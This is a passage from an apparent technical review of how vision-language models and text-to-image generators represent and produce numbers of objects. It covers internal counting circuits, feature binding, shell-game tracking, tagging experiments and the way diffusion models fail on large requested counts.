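Replacing the visual tokens before about layer 15 of 28 changed the answer. After that, replacing them had less and less effect, while replacing the last token of the prompt had more, with a peak at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to collect information about number from across the picture and move it to the position where the answer begins, mainly between layers 15 and 22. *Getting to the Point* (2026) describes a similar two-stage pattern in versions of the same model trained specially to count.

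Only 43 of the model's 784 attention heads had much effect on the answer when Che and colleagues patched them one at a time. Two groups stand out:

- **Routing heads**, in the middle layers, attend mostly to the picture and pass information about number to the text positions.
- **Aggregation heads**, in the late layers, pay less attention to the picture and work mainly with what earlier layers have already collected.

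The researchers interpreted heads by identifying the tokens that each head's output made more likely. For one aggregation head, the top token was the correct number 77% of the time. When there were many dots, another late head made number words more likely, along with Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible". Such a head might help an error probe, but it may simply respond to the number of dots.

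InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B also transfer the count to the last token of the prompt, but LLaVA-1.5 does not. Che and colleagues suggest that its training never fully developed this route. LLaVA-1.5 was right on only 24% of the dot images, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL, but a comparison of four models can't establish that the missing transfer is why it counts badly.

These experiments show that the model uses internal information about number to produce its answer, something neither a probe nor steering with the answer key can establish. But a successful patch changes the answer from one correct label to another, so the method mostly describes how the model counts when it gets the number right. When the model miscounts a picture, the information could be wrong before the transfer or become wrong afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tracing on the model's mistakes.

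### What "the model knows the count" can mean

An adult who knows that there are twelve chairs can say the number, compare it with another and notice if someone else gets it wrong. These abilities can come apart in a model, so the claim that it "knows" the count could mean any of the following:

- **The items are there to be counted.** The model's activity distinguishes each chair, so someone with access to it could work out the total. Pang and colleagues' hidden number shows this.
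- **The activity contains a total.** A simple probe can read the number, or something close to it, from a single vector, as in Khoshnoodi and Bargal's exercise clips.
- **The model uses the total.** Replacing the internal information about number changes the answer accordingly, as in Che and colleagues' patching experiments.
- **The total is available for other tasks.** The model can also use it to answer a different question about the same picture.

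*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports experiments in which these meanings give different answers. The researchers showed models two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each colour. People got all the numbers right 93.3% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did so for 3.0% of the objects, but a probe on the vectors entering its language model recovered all the numbers for 65.0%.

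The probe could select which parts of the picture to use, and it learned from 800 labelled objects, so it may have done much of the counting itself. Simpler probes trained on the 100 test objects never got above 3.5%. If the researchers had used only these probes, they might have concluded that the information was missing.

Further training on the same 800 objects, with the vision encoder unchanged, raised the language model's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. The encoder's vectors must therefore have contained enough information to count the blocks. But the model may have learned to count them during the extra training, so the result doesn't show that the original model had counted them and failed to report the number.

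Even the trained model could not always use its counts. The researchers asked it which colours were most common, which follows from the number of blocks of each colour. For objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, it answered correctly from the pictures only 40.8% of the time. When they gave it its own counts as text, it was right 99.4% of the time.

When a VLM answers "ten" for twelve chairs, its internal activity may well contain enough information for a better answer. The exercise clips show that it can contain a better estimate even at the last step. But none of these experiments shows that a model had generally computed the exact number and then failed to output it. Most are compatible with a model that registers the objects, forms a rough total and has no reliable way to turn that total into the right number word.

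## Can vision-language models keep track of separate objects?

To count twelve chairs, a person has to treat each chair as separate and remember which ones they have counted. People use object files to keep a few items apart. Probes show that VLMs register the objects in a picture, but a model could register all twelve chairs and still confuse two of them, skip one or count one twice.

### The binding problem

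Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle. A system could represent it by switching on four units that stand for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". But a blue square and a red circle would switch on the same four units, so the system could not tell the two pictures apart. It also needs to bind the features, or keep track of which ones belong to the same object. The binding problem is the question of how a system can do this when it uses the same units to represent different objects.

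A system could avoid the problem by having a separate unit for every combination of colour and shape. With fifteen colours and fifteen shapes, it would need 225 units instead of 30 shared ones, and nothing it learned about red squares would help it with red circles. Shared units avoid both drawbacks, but they allow objects with common features to interfere with one another.

People make binding errors too. When they have to answer quickly or their attention is overloaded, they may report a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle. Given time, they avoid such errors by attending to one object after another.

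Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, first proposed that VLMs miscount because of the binding problem. They began with a search task in which GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to find a green circle among red ones. The models were always right, even with 50 red circles. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The models therefore had trouble when the target shared its features with the other objects, and a large number of objects alone was not enough to cause errors.

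If objects interfere because they share units, a model should count dissimilar objects more accurately than similar ones. Campbell and colleagues found this pattern when they showed the models up to twenty shapes. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, lowest when all the objects were identical, and in between when only the colours or only the shapes varied. Accuracy was high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six.

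But swapped features cannot explain why identical objects are hardest to count, because a red circle given the colour of another red circle is still a red circle. The model may be confusing the circles themselves, as Hou and colleagues suggested for their own results, perhaps because it does not bind each one firmly to its place. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the models to describe every object before giving a total. A model that has written "gold heart, teal cloud" can easily check whether it has already listed the heart, but it can't tell which circles it has already listed if they are all described as "red circle".

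A third task gives more direct evidence that the models swap features between objects. The models had to describe every object in a crowded picture. If a picture contains a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors when the picture contained more trios like this.

### Does anything in a model work like an object file?

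In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked inside Qwen2-VL-7B to see how it keeps objects apart. They gave it a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and asked it to describe the remaining object. In the middle layers, the activity at the end of the caption reflected that object's position. A few layers later, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model seems to work out the position first and then use it to look up the other features.

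The researchers use the term "position ID" for the model's internal code for a place. To check that the model uses these codes, they swapped the position IDs of two of the four objects in a picture. When they did this in the later layers, the model nearly always named the other object's colour.

When objects shared features, their position IDs were weaker and accuracy was lower. The researchers then replaced the weak position IDs with average position IDs from pictures of dissimilar objects.

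| Grid | Dissimilar objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, position ID replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, it came from pictures in which the missing object was in the same place, so it effectively gave the model the object's location. The result shows that a clear position ID helps the model retrieve the right features, but not that the model had already found the right place itself.

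*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces binding by place to signals about the objects' order. These signals come mainly from the vision encoder and partly from the language model, and amplifying them corrected binding failures in natural images.

A position ID resembles the pointers that Trick and Pylyshyn proposed for human vision, because it picks out an item without describing it. But an object file stays with its object when the object moves, and experiments with still pictures cannot show whether a position ID would also follow a moving object.

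### Following objects that move

The shell game is a good test of whether a model can keep track of separate objects. Someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, and the player has to say where the ball is. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) gave models computer-generated videos with three cups and five swaps. In March 2026, every model they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most models were nearly perfect when the cups stayed still, but accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. Even with two cups, the models did not do significantly better than guessing.

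The game is hard for a model that answers immediately, because each swap's effect depends on the swaps before it and the model has a fixed number of layers to work through them. Liu and Lee prove that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such model can track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. The proof doesn't cover two cups, where it's enough to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and it can't explain failures after one swap. But it suggests that writing down intermediate steps should help. After Liu and Lee trained a model called Molmo2 to write out each object's path, it solved at least 90% of the games.

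Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested newer models in October 2026 and added videos of real cup games.

| Model | Computer-generated cup games | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 36% |
| Molmo2, trained to write out paths | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 93% |

Molmo2's training did not carry over to real videos. GPT-6.1 does follow hidden objects, and it still scored 91% when the researchers mirrored the real videos, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. Both GPT models reasoned before answering. They may have written down where the ball was after each swap, or they may have something more like an object file. We can't tell which from the scores. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since versions of Qwen3-VL that reason also scored no better than guessing.

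Yang and colleagues also gave the models a separate program that follows each cup. The model only had to say which cup the ball had gone under, and the program supplied that cup's final position. With this help, Qwen3-VL-8B solved all the computer-generated games, so it could evidently see where the ball went but not keep track of the cup afterwards. It solved only 51% of the real games, even with the program.

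### What pointing changes

If people avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time, a model might benefit from doing the same. Molmo-7B, an earlier relative of Molmo2, learned to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving a total. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the model's attention focuses on each object as it writes that object's coordinates, although nobody had trained its attention to do this.

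The researchers then replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later object. The model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. When they inserted the pattern for an earlier object instead, the model did not start again from there. It seems to keep a record of which objects it has counted, and the coordinates it has already written could be part of that record.

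They also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on pictures of up to ten shapes. One version gave the total immediately, while the other first pointed to each object and described it. On pictures of eleven to fifteen shapes, the first version's accuracy dropped to 0%, but the second still counted well.

Better binding may not be the only reason. The first version had never needed to answer "eleven" in this training, much like the model that had never seen more than 49 stones on a Go board. The second numbered the objects, so it could reach eleven by continuing its list. But numbering can't explain the whole difference, because a version that numbered and described the objects without giving coordinates did worse than the second. Pointing also helped in a search task where the only answers were "true" and "false". After training on pictures with a single target, the version that answered immediately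 did worse when there were more targets, even though it should have been easier to find one. The pointing version did not have this problem.

On photographs, both versions struggled even with numbers they had seen in training. *Getting to the Point* reports a clearer benefit on real images, where training models to point improved accuracy by up to 11.9% over training them to answer directly. The most accurate totals came from counting the coordinates the models had written.

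### Letting models tag what they count

Jia and colleagues tested whether existing models count better if they can mark the objects, as children do by pointing. When the model gives coordinates, software draws a numbered tag at each one and returns the picture. It then prompts the model to check for missing or repeated tags. The software does not recognise objects, so the position of every tag comes from the model.

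The study used nine models and 682 images, which consisted of black dots and other simple shapes, everyday photographs with 2 to 10 objects, and crowded photographs with 8 to 80. For images with known object positions, the researchers compared the tags with those positions and sorted the errors into four kinds:

- **Omission:** an object has no tag.
- **Duplicate:** an object has a second tag.
- **Phantom:** a tag is not on any object.
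- **Mismatch:** the model's total differs from the number of tags.

The table's second column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model is right at least 80% of the time without tags, with a 95% confidence interval. The other columns describe the model's tags on dots and crowded photographs.

| Model | Exact up to | Omissions per 100 objects | Duplicates per 100 objects | Phantoms per 100 objects | Total matches tags |
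|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 15 | 1 | 13 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 22 | 1 | 22 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 78 | 8 | 55 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 28 | 4 | 21 | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 79 | 2 | 32 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 31 | 30 | 86 | 81% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 47 | 10 | 100 | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 47 | 11 | 45 | 95% |
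| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 69 | 3 | 53 | 93% |

The gap between the two best Gemini models and most of the others is too large to be chance, but some of the individual figures are uncertain. Grok 4.20 was tested on only four dot pictures of each size, so a few mistakes could lower its measured range a lot. Across all the dot pictures in the shared test, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 52% and 48% for the two Qwen models.

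Crowded photographs were much harder. Gemini 3.7 Flash named the right number for 52% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 51%, while the other models scored between 11% and 25%. When a photograph showed 61 to 80 objects, even the two best models were right only about a fifth of the time. The photographs come from FSC-147, the collection Hou and colleagues also used.

#### Tags rarely help

Tagging rarely made the models more accurate. Across nine models and three kinds of image, tags reliably improved accuracy over direct answers in two of 27 comparisons and reliably reduced it in four. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% on the everyday photographs, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 48% to 18% on the dots. The researchers also had models list coordinates without seeing any tags, and this worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons.

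The main obstacle was imprecise pointing. Even among tags close enough to count as correct, GPT-5 mini's typical tag was about 31 pixels from the centre of its object in a picture 768 pixels high, more than twice the radius of a typical dot. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the distance was about one pixel. A tag that misses its object counts as both an omission and a phantom, so for the less precise models these two columns may reflect pointing errors more than counting errors. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had an omission rate of 78% but named twenty dots reliably, which would be unlikely if it had really overlooked that many objects.

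Some of these models may also be able to locate an object but not give its position in the required coordinates. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine regions of a photograph contained an object. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in words, 59.5% when they were coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999, and 20% when they were pixel coordinates. The 0-to-999 scale suits Qwen3-VL but barely helped another model. Jia and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1,000 for every model, which may have disadvantaged some of them.

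The tags are more informative when a model points well. On crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects but tagged only about 4 twice. Children who lose their place also skip objects more often than they count them twice.

These models also seem to base their totals on the tags. In one test, the software secretly removed a correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of cases, and its total usually matched the number of tags it could see. GPT-5 mini replaced it in only 33%. When a model's total did not match its number of tags, the total was closer to the true count 83% of the time, so the models must have had another estimate to draw on.

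#### Counting in reverse

One of Gelman and Gallistel's counting principles is that the order in which objects are counted doesn't matter. Jia and colleagues tested this by asking models to tag the dots in the same 68 pictures from top left to bottom right, and then in reverse. Hosted models can give different answers to an identical request, so they also ran each order twice.

| Model | Same total when repeating the order | Same total when reversing the order |
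|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% |

Reversing the order made almost no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash but changed the totals of the other three models. This was partly because working backwards is harder, and Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 60% to 47%. To remove this difficulty, the researchers turned the pictures upside down and asked for the normal order, so that the models would reach the dots in reverse. Flash-Lite's accuracy no longer fell, but its totals still differed about ten percentage points more often than when it repeated the same order. A model that kept a reliable record of each dot would not be affected by the order in this way.

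### Does a limit of four explain the errors?

In 2024, Campbell and colleagues found a limit of about five objects, which looked much like the human limit on subitizing. But the numbers of dots that models can name reliably show no such shared limit, and the shell game results do not fit a fixed capacity of about four objects either. Many models could not follow a ball under one of two cups, which would need only two object files. Qwen3-VL-8B reliably names the number of dots up to six but does no better than guessing with three moving cups.

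The ranges for dots also can't be compared directly with human subitizing, because some models may have been counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced about 3,100 tokens of hidden reasoning before giving a number for 150 dots. When the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-5 mini, its range fell from seven to two. The Qwen models used no hidden reasoning, but their ranges of six and seven were still above the human limit of about four.

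In Campbell and colleagues' explanation, interference depends on how similar the objects are as well as how many there are, so there need not be a fixed limit. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that VLMs are poor at working through a picture step by step, and reports as evidence that models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people also slow down when similar objects interfere. Training models to point helps them, and both explanations fit this result better than a fixed number of slots does, because writing down coordinates makes a model deal with one object at a time and leaves a record of those it has already counted.

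## What decides how many objects an image generator draws?

A VLM can write down coordinates and process the chairs one at a time, but a diffusion model updates the whole picture at every step. All the chairs therefore take shape together, and the model never finishes one and then counts how many are left. The prompt, the starting noise and the model's training together determine how many it draws.

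### How accuracy falls as the number rises

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, generated more than 52,000 images with twelve models and asked five people to judge each image. The three tasks in their test, GeckoNum, use prompts that ask for exact numbers ("7 kangaroos"), rough quantities such as "many" or "no", and parts and fractions, such as a pizza cut into three slices.

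DALL·E 3 was the most accurate of the twelve models at drawing an exact number of objects, with 45.2% correct. On the simplest prompts, its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three and by 23 from three to four. Ten of the models did better when the prompt gave the number as a word than as a digit, and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. The models had probably learned some numbers together with particular nouns, since someone who understands "three" can apply it to any kind of object.

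Later generators handle small numbers better. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on GeckoNum's simplest prompts and counted the objects by hand. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for each requested number.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 71 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 13 |
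| FLUX.1 [pro] | 88 | 95 | 83 | 76 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rewarded for small counts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o produces a picture piece by piece, yet when asked for ten objects it drew the right number only 13% of the time. Drawing the whole picture at once therefore can't be the only reason generators miss the number. The third model's sharp drop in accuracy after four objects looks like the human limit on subitizing, but its extra training on small numbers is a simpler explanation. FLUX.1 [pro] did much better with nine objects than with eight or ten, perhaps because nine fill a three-by-three grid.

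Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, tested fifteen models on requests for up to fifteen objects. Accuracy was about 60% to 80% for one to five objects, 10% to 30% for six to ten, and mostly below 10% for eleven to fifteen. These figures overstate how often a single picture is correct, because each model drew four pictures per prompt and passed if any was right. If the pictures are independent, a pass rate of 10% means that only about 2.6% of single pictures are correct.

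*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, five of them commercial, on prompts for up to 100 objects. Three object detectors counted the objects in the images. In its basic form, the score is one minus the error that Testolin and colleagues used, with a minimum of zero, so a system that draws 9 chairs when the user asks for 90 scores 0.10. The table gives average scores for prompts with one kind of object. Researchers designed two of the methods, CountGen and Bounded Attention, to control how many objects appear or where they go.

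| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| CountGen | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The commercial systems followed the same pattern. None of the systems shown reached 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects or exceeded 0.16 for 76 to 100 on a version of the score that gives uncertain detections less weight.

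All nine systems performed poorly above 50 objects, but their exact scores in that range are not very reliable. People who counted the same pictures agreed well up to 25 objects and poorly above 75, and above 75 the detectors' counts also matched the human counts only loosely. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat the range above 50 as a stress test. Half of their prompts also asked for flaws such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make objects harder to count even when the generator follows the prompt exactly. The OpenAI pictures came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, so they aren't evidence about ChatGPT Images 2.0.

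### Do the objects compete for places?

Wadhwa and colleagues offer one explanation for why large numbers are so much harder. Suppose a picture has M places where an object could appear as a separate item, and the generator assigns each of n requested objects to a place at random. If two objects land in the same place, they merge and the viewer sees one. Any given place stays empty with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the average number of visible objects is

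visible objects = M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

A generator might also partly coordinate the objects. In the last column of this example, which assumes 50 places, each chair has a 50% chance of going straight to a free place and otherwise lands at random.

| Chairs requested | Average number missing | Chance that none is missing | Average number missing with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 24% | 0.6 |
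| 24 | 4.8 | 0.1% | 2.6 |

When a prompt asks for twice as many chairs, roughly four times as many go missing, because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number requested. Coordination halves the number of missing chairs.

The model predicts that orderly layouts help, and prompts for a grid scored higher on average (0.45) than prompts for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32). But grids might also score higher because their objects are larger, their backgrounds are plainer, or detectors find their objects more easily. Wadhwa and colleagues say their results don't establish collisions as the only cause.

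Collisions also can't explain why a generator draws too many objects, as all twelve models in Kajić and colleagues' test tended to do when asked for up to ten. A prior for a typical number of objects would explain errors in both directions, since it would raise small numbers and lower large ones.

### Does the starting noise fix the number?

Zhao and colleagues first asked whether generators just need more examples. Photographs of large groups rarely come with a reliable count, so the researchers made their own pictures by pasting 1 to 50 line drawings of the same object onto a grey background. They then fine-tuned three models (trained them further on new data), with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures. They tested the models by having them draw rabbits, which did not appear in the training pictures.

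Exact accuracy stayed below 23% for every model and every amount of data, although the counts did get closer to the request. FLUX.1-dev, the largest model, missed by 13.8 rabbits on average before fine-tuning and by 4.3 after training on 1,000 pictures. With 500,000 pictures, it still missed by 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that the problem is inherent in diffusion models and that scaling up won't solve it. They trained only a small set of added weights, for at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 640,000 pictures in total. Each picture was therefore used about 1.3 times with the largest data set and up to 640 times with the smallest. The experiment shows that more variety doesn't help when the amount of training stays the same. The three models also differ in their original training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

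The researchers also gave the generators a kind of naming task, in which the model had to match a number to an existing picture. They added noise to a picture of rabbits and had the model estimate that noise with the prompt "A photo of k rabbits" for each k from 1 to 50. The k that gave the best estimate counted as the model's answer. Before fine-tuning, FLUX.1-dev's answers clustered around 14 for small groups and 30 for large ones. After fine-tuning, they were fairly precise below ten but not above. The model therefore had trouble connecting large numbers with pictures even when it didn't have to draw the objects itself.

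Zhao and colleagues investigated what determines the number by combining 100 starting noises with 3,000 prompts each in a fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev. Each noise tended to produce certain numbers of objects. When the prompts requested 30 to 50 objects, about half the pictures from a given noise had counts close to a few values, whatever the prompt said. The objects also appeared in nearly the same positions each time.

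If the noise determines where objects go, marking positions in the noise could control how many objects the model draws. The researchers had a program choose a box for each requested object and reduce the noise inside it to a tenth of its strength. They trained the model with this modified noise. For comparison, they tried prompts that described each object separately ("object 1", "object 2" and so on).

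| Exact accuracy | Up to 10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Over 30 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, ordinary noise | 78% | 19% | 3% | 4% | 20.0% |
| Prompt describes each object | 83% | 30% | 8% | 8% | 25.8% |
| Layout written into the noise | 88% | 95% | 96% | 75% | 85.3% |

The program has already chosen forty boxes and marked them in the noise, so the model only has to draw a rabbit in each box and no longer has to turn the word "forty" into the right number of rabbits. The result shows that the model can draw forty separate rabbits. The method also helped in realistic scenes with two to six objects, where a different way of marking the noise worked best and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

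### Ignoring the number or following it loosely

A generator that draws nine chairs when someone asks for twenty may be ignoring the word "twenty", or it may be making a poor estimate. Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Same Layout, Different Count* that exact accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two when the request is for more than about ten objects.

Suppose a generator follows the request like a person with an unusually noisy ANS. If the user asks for c objects, it draws

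number drawn = round(c × e^(s × z))

where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution and s sets the amount of scatter. With s = 0.4, about two-thirds of the pictures for a request of 20 will show between 13 and 30 objects. Only about 5% will show exactly 20. But if someone asks the same generator for 12 objects and then for 25, the chance that the second picture has more objects is

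Φ(ln(25/12) / (0.4 × √2)) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90%

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal number is below the value in brackets. A generator that ignores the request might also be exact 5% of the time, but it will draw more objects for 25 than for 12 in only half the cases where the numbers differ.

Yue and Vance's test therefore uses the order of the counts. They keep the object and the starting noise the same, change only the number in the prompt, and calculate

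order = share of pairs in which the larger request gives more objects, leaving out ties

For example, suppose that with one starting noise, a generator draws these pictures:

| Chairs requested | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs drawn | 9 | 13 | 11 | 13 |

None of the pictures has the requested number of chairs. Of the six pairs of requests, one is a tie, because the requests for 16 and 25 give the same number of chairs. In four of the other five, the larger request gives more chairs, so the order is 4/5, or 0.8. An order of 1 means a larger request always gives more objects, and 0.5 means the requested number has no consistent effect. Using the same noise for each request also removes differences unrelated to the request, such as when a particular noise always leads to large chairs and therefore few of them.

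The researchers tested five openly available models without fine-tuning them. People who never saw the prompts counted the objects in the images. The table also shows what estimators with a scatter of 0.45 or 0.30 would score if the same people counted the objects in their pictures. These scores include the effect of people's counting mistakes.

| Model | Order, 2–8 objects | Order, 12–25 objects | Exact, 12–30 objects |
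|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| SD3.5-M | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Loose estimators | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | 5–7% |

All five models follow requests for small numbers of objects. Past ten, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still follow the request about as well as a loose estimator, while FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-M (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) soon stop following it. SD3.5-M's exact accuracy of 4% is nearly the same as a loose estimator's, so that score alone would not have shown the difference between them.

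The figures are uncertain because they come from sixteen kinds of object, with one starting noise for each. SD3.5-M's order for 12 to 25 objects could plausibly lie between 0.43 and 0.69, and Qwen-Image's between 0.65 and 0.90. SDXL's result depends on the objects. Its order rose to 0.78 with types the researchers had selected because they are easy to tell apart.

Even the better models had an order of only 0.59 (Qwen-Image) and 0.44 (FLUX.2 [klein]) on pairs that included a request for thirty.

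These results are also evidence against collisions as the main explanation for some models. If objects merged when they were put in the same place, asking for more would still give more visible objects on average. With 50 places, a request for 30 would give about 23. But SD3.5-M's median stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for every request from 12 to 30, and FLUX.1-dev's fell to one or two when the request was for 30.

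Scores based on the size of the error have a similar weakness to exact accuracy. A generator that drew sixteen objects whatever the user asked for would have an average error of 0.27 on requests past ten. The two loose estimators would have errors of 0.25 and 0.38, so the generator that always drew sixteen would score better than the second estimator, whose output does depend on the request. NumBench uses scores of this kind, so we can't tell from them which of its systems still respond to the requested number.

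### The same layout with a different count

Yue and Vance also tested whether the starting noise fixes the number of objects in models not fine-tuned on counting. They generated pictures with SD3.5-M, changing one thing at a time, and measured how much the layout and the count changed. To compare layouts, they shrank both pictures to 24 by 24 pixels and calculated the correlation between them. To compare counts, they used the average change in log(1 + count). Going from 9 objects to 12 or 13 changes this value by about 0.3.

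| What changed, with requests of 12 to 30 | Similarity of layout | Change in count, as people counted it |
|---|---|---|
| The number in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The whole starting noise | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Only the fine detail of the noise | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Nothing (other people counted the same pictures) | – | 0.12 |

Changing the number in the prompt left most of the layout in place, as Zhao and colleagues had found. But it changed the count almost as much as completely new noise did, and the prompt with the larger number produced more objects in only about half of the pairs. Past ten, the requested number still affected the picture but no longer controlled how many objects appeared.

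For the third row, the researchers kept the coarse pattern of the noise and replaced everything finer than an eighth of the picture's width. The layout remained, but the count changed about two-thirds as much as it did with a new number (plausible range 0.38 to 1.20). In SD3.5-M, the coarse noise sets the composition of a crowded picture, but the number of objects also depends on much finer detail in the noise.

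This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the same noise leads to about the same number of objects regardless of the prompt. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on separate line drawings against a plain background, and they suggest that this strengthens the influence of the noise, because a model learns a layout from noise more easily than it learns a number from text. Yue and Vance's result is the better guide to SD3.5-M as released. It fits FLUX.1-dev less well, because changing the requested number affected how many objects that model drew more than changing the noise did, though not in a reliable direction.

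### What happens to the number word

The prompt vectors that SD3.5-M's text encoders produce distinguish large numbers from one another. Yue and Vance trained a simple probe on one of these vectors and tested it on large numbers it had not seen in training. The probe ordered them correctly relative to other numbers 89% of the time. This is evidence against the explanation that the word "twenty" has no effect because the text encoder loses it.

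The number word could also come too late to affect the count. The researchers swapped one number for another during five of the forty steps. Swapping in a small number moved the count towards that number only if the swap came at the very beginning. Swapping in a large number at the beginning changed 64% of the counts, but only 46% of those changes went in the right direction.

Prompts in general typically take effect early in the process of making a picture. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 [schnell], which makes a picture in four steps. Suppressing the model's internal signals for the word "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

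Yue and Vance tried several ways to make SD3.5-M follow large numbers:

- They amplified the difference that the number makes in the early steps. Small numbers stayed in order and large ones stayed out of order.
- They took the change that turns "two" into "four" and added it to a request for twelve. The median count fell from eight objects to four.
- They trained the model on 1,653 of its own pictures, labelled with the number of objects in each. It learned numbers up to about twelve. Past that, people's counts showed no clear advantage over a model trained with shuffled labels.

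The model with shuffled labels drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so SD3.5-M can draw large groups. Like a subset-knower, it does not link each large number word to a specific quantity. This evidence comes from only one training method, though, and another might establish the link.

#### Features that order numbers but don't fix them

Mazur and colleagues studied smaller numbers in more detail by training substitute networks that imitate parts of FLUX.1 [schnell] with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "five". One image-side feature responded about equally to pictures of three and five apples, and five times as strongly to five apples as to one. It seems to detect that there are several objects, but not how many.

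On the text side, the prompt "three red apples" mainly activated features for "three", with some activity for "two" and "several". "Five red apples" activated features for every number from two to eight. To find out what these features do, the researchers asked for five objects and multiplied the activity of one number's features by 30.

| Number amplified | Average number of objects drawn |
|---|---|
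| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Amplifying the features for larger numbers produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the average further from five. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the model represents the order of numbers well but has no sharp representation of each value. The evidence for ordering is convincing because it comes from the model's own features and holds across all four numbers, although only one person counted the objects in the pictures. The exact averages are weaker evidence because multiplying a feature's activity by 30 takes the model far outside its normal range, and might add objects in general as well as shift the count toward a particular number.

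#### Why "no" is hard to draw

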